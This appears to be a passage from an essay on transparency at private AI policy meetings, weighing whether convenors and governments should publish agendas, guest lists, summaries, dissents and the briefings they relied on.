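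An agenda can show outsiders what a meeting chose not to discuss. St George's House, a conference centre at Windsor Castle, held a consultation on AI two weeks before the Bletchley summit. According to the centre's *AI* (2024), the four working groups dealt with misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities, and lawmaking, and the framework deliberately left out existential risk and bias. Readers may find this choice strange, but they can argue with it because the centre disclosed it. Otherwise, they might have concluded that the guests had considered existential risk and found nothing to say about it.

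The same centre published its guests' names and employers. St George's House (2023) lists, among others, a technology officer from Microsoft, the head of the Ministry of Defence's AI centre and a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute. Publishing names would do more harm at a meeting like the one at Dumfries House, where a Chinese guest might have stayed at home if he had expected to see his name in a British press release. Garrabrant's suggested opt-out would let such guests withhold their names, and the convenor could still state their sectors.

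Summaries best answer the legitimacy objection if they cover what participants rejected. For example, the public would have learned more about the Insight Forums from a paragraph on the arguments for and against a licensing agency than from the show of hands. However, guests who know a summary is coming may spend their time trying to get their preferred wording into it. The convenor can reduce this by asking someone with no stake in the subject to write it, and by letting guests correct mistakes but not delete arguments they dislike.

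Dissents seem the most dangerous thing to publish because they interest journalists and may point to a particular guest, though the easiest to trace often come from people who have already made them in public. If Ditchley had reported that one participant wanted the principles to demand a slowdown, many readers would have guessed Benanti, and this would not have harmed him. An engineer who thinks her own employer should slow down is in much more danger. To protect her, a convenor should publish the number of people who objected to each principle, and print their reasons only if they agree. Publishing the number carries little risk in a group of 30, but in a group of five the other guests' employers could probably work out who objected.

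A government can also publish the evidence it relied on. In late November 2026 Burnham spoke privately to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives the date of the calls and the questions he asked, but not the answers. Burnham also asked Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. Officials who expect publication may write more cautiously, and some will share their real worries only by telephone. Even so, Parliament can question the institute about a published letter, but it can only guess what Amodei and Hassabis told the prime minister.
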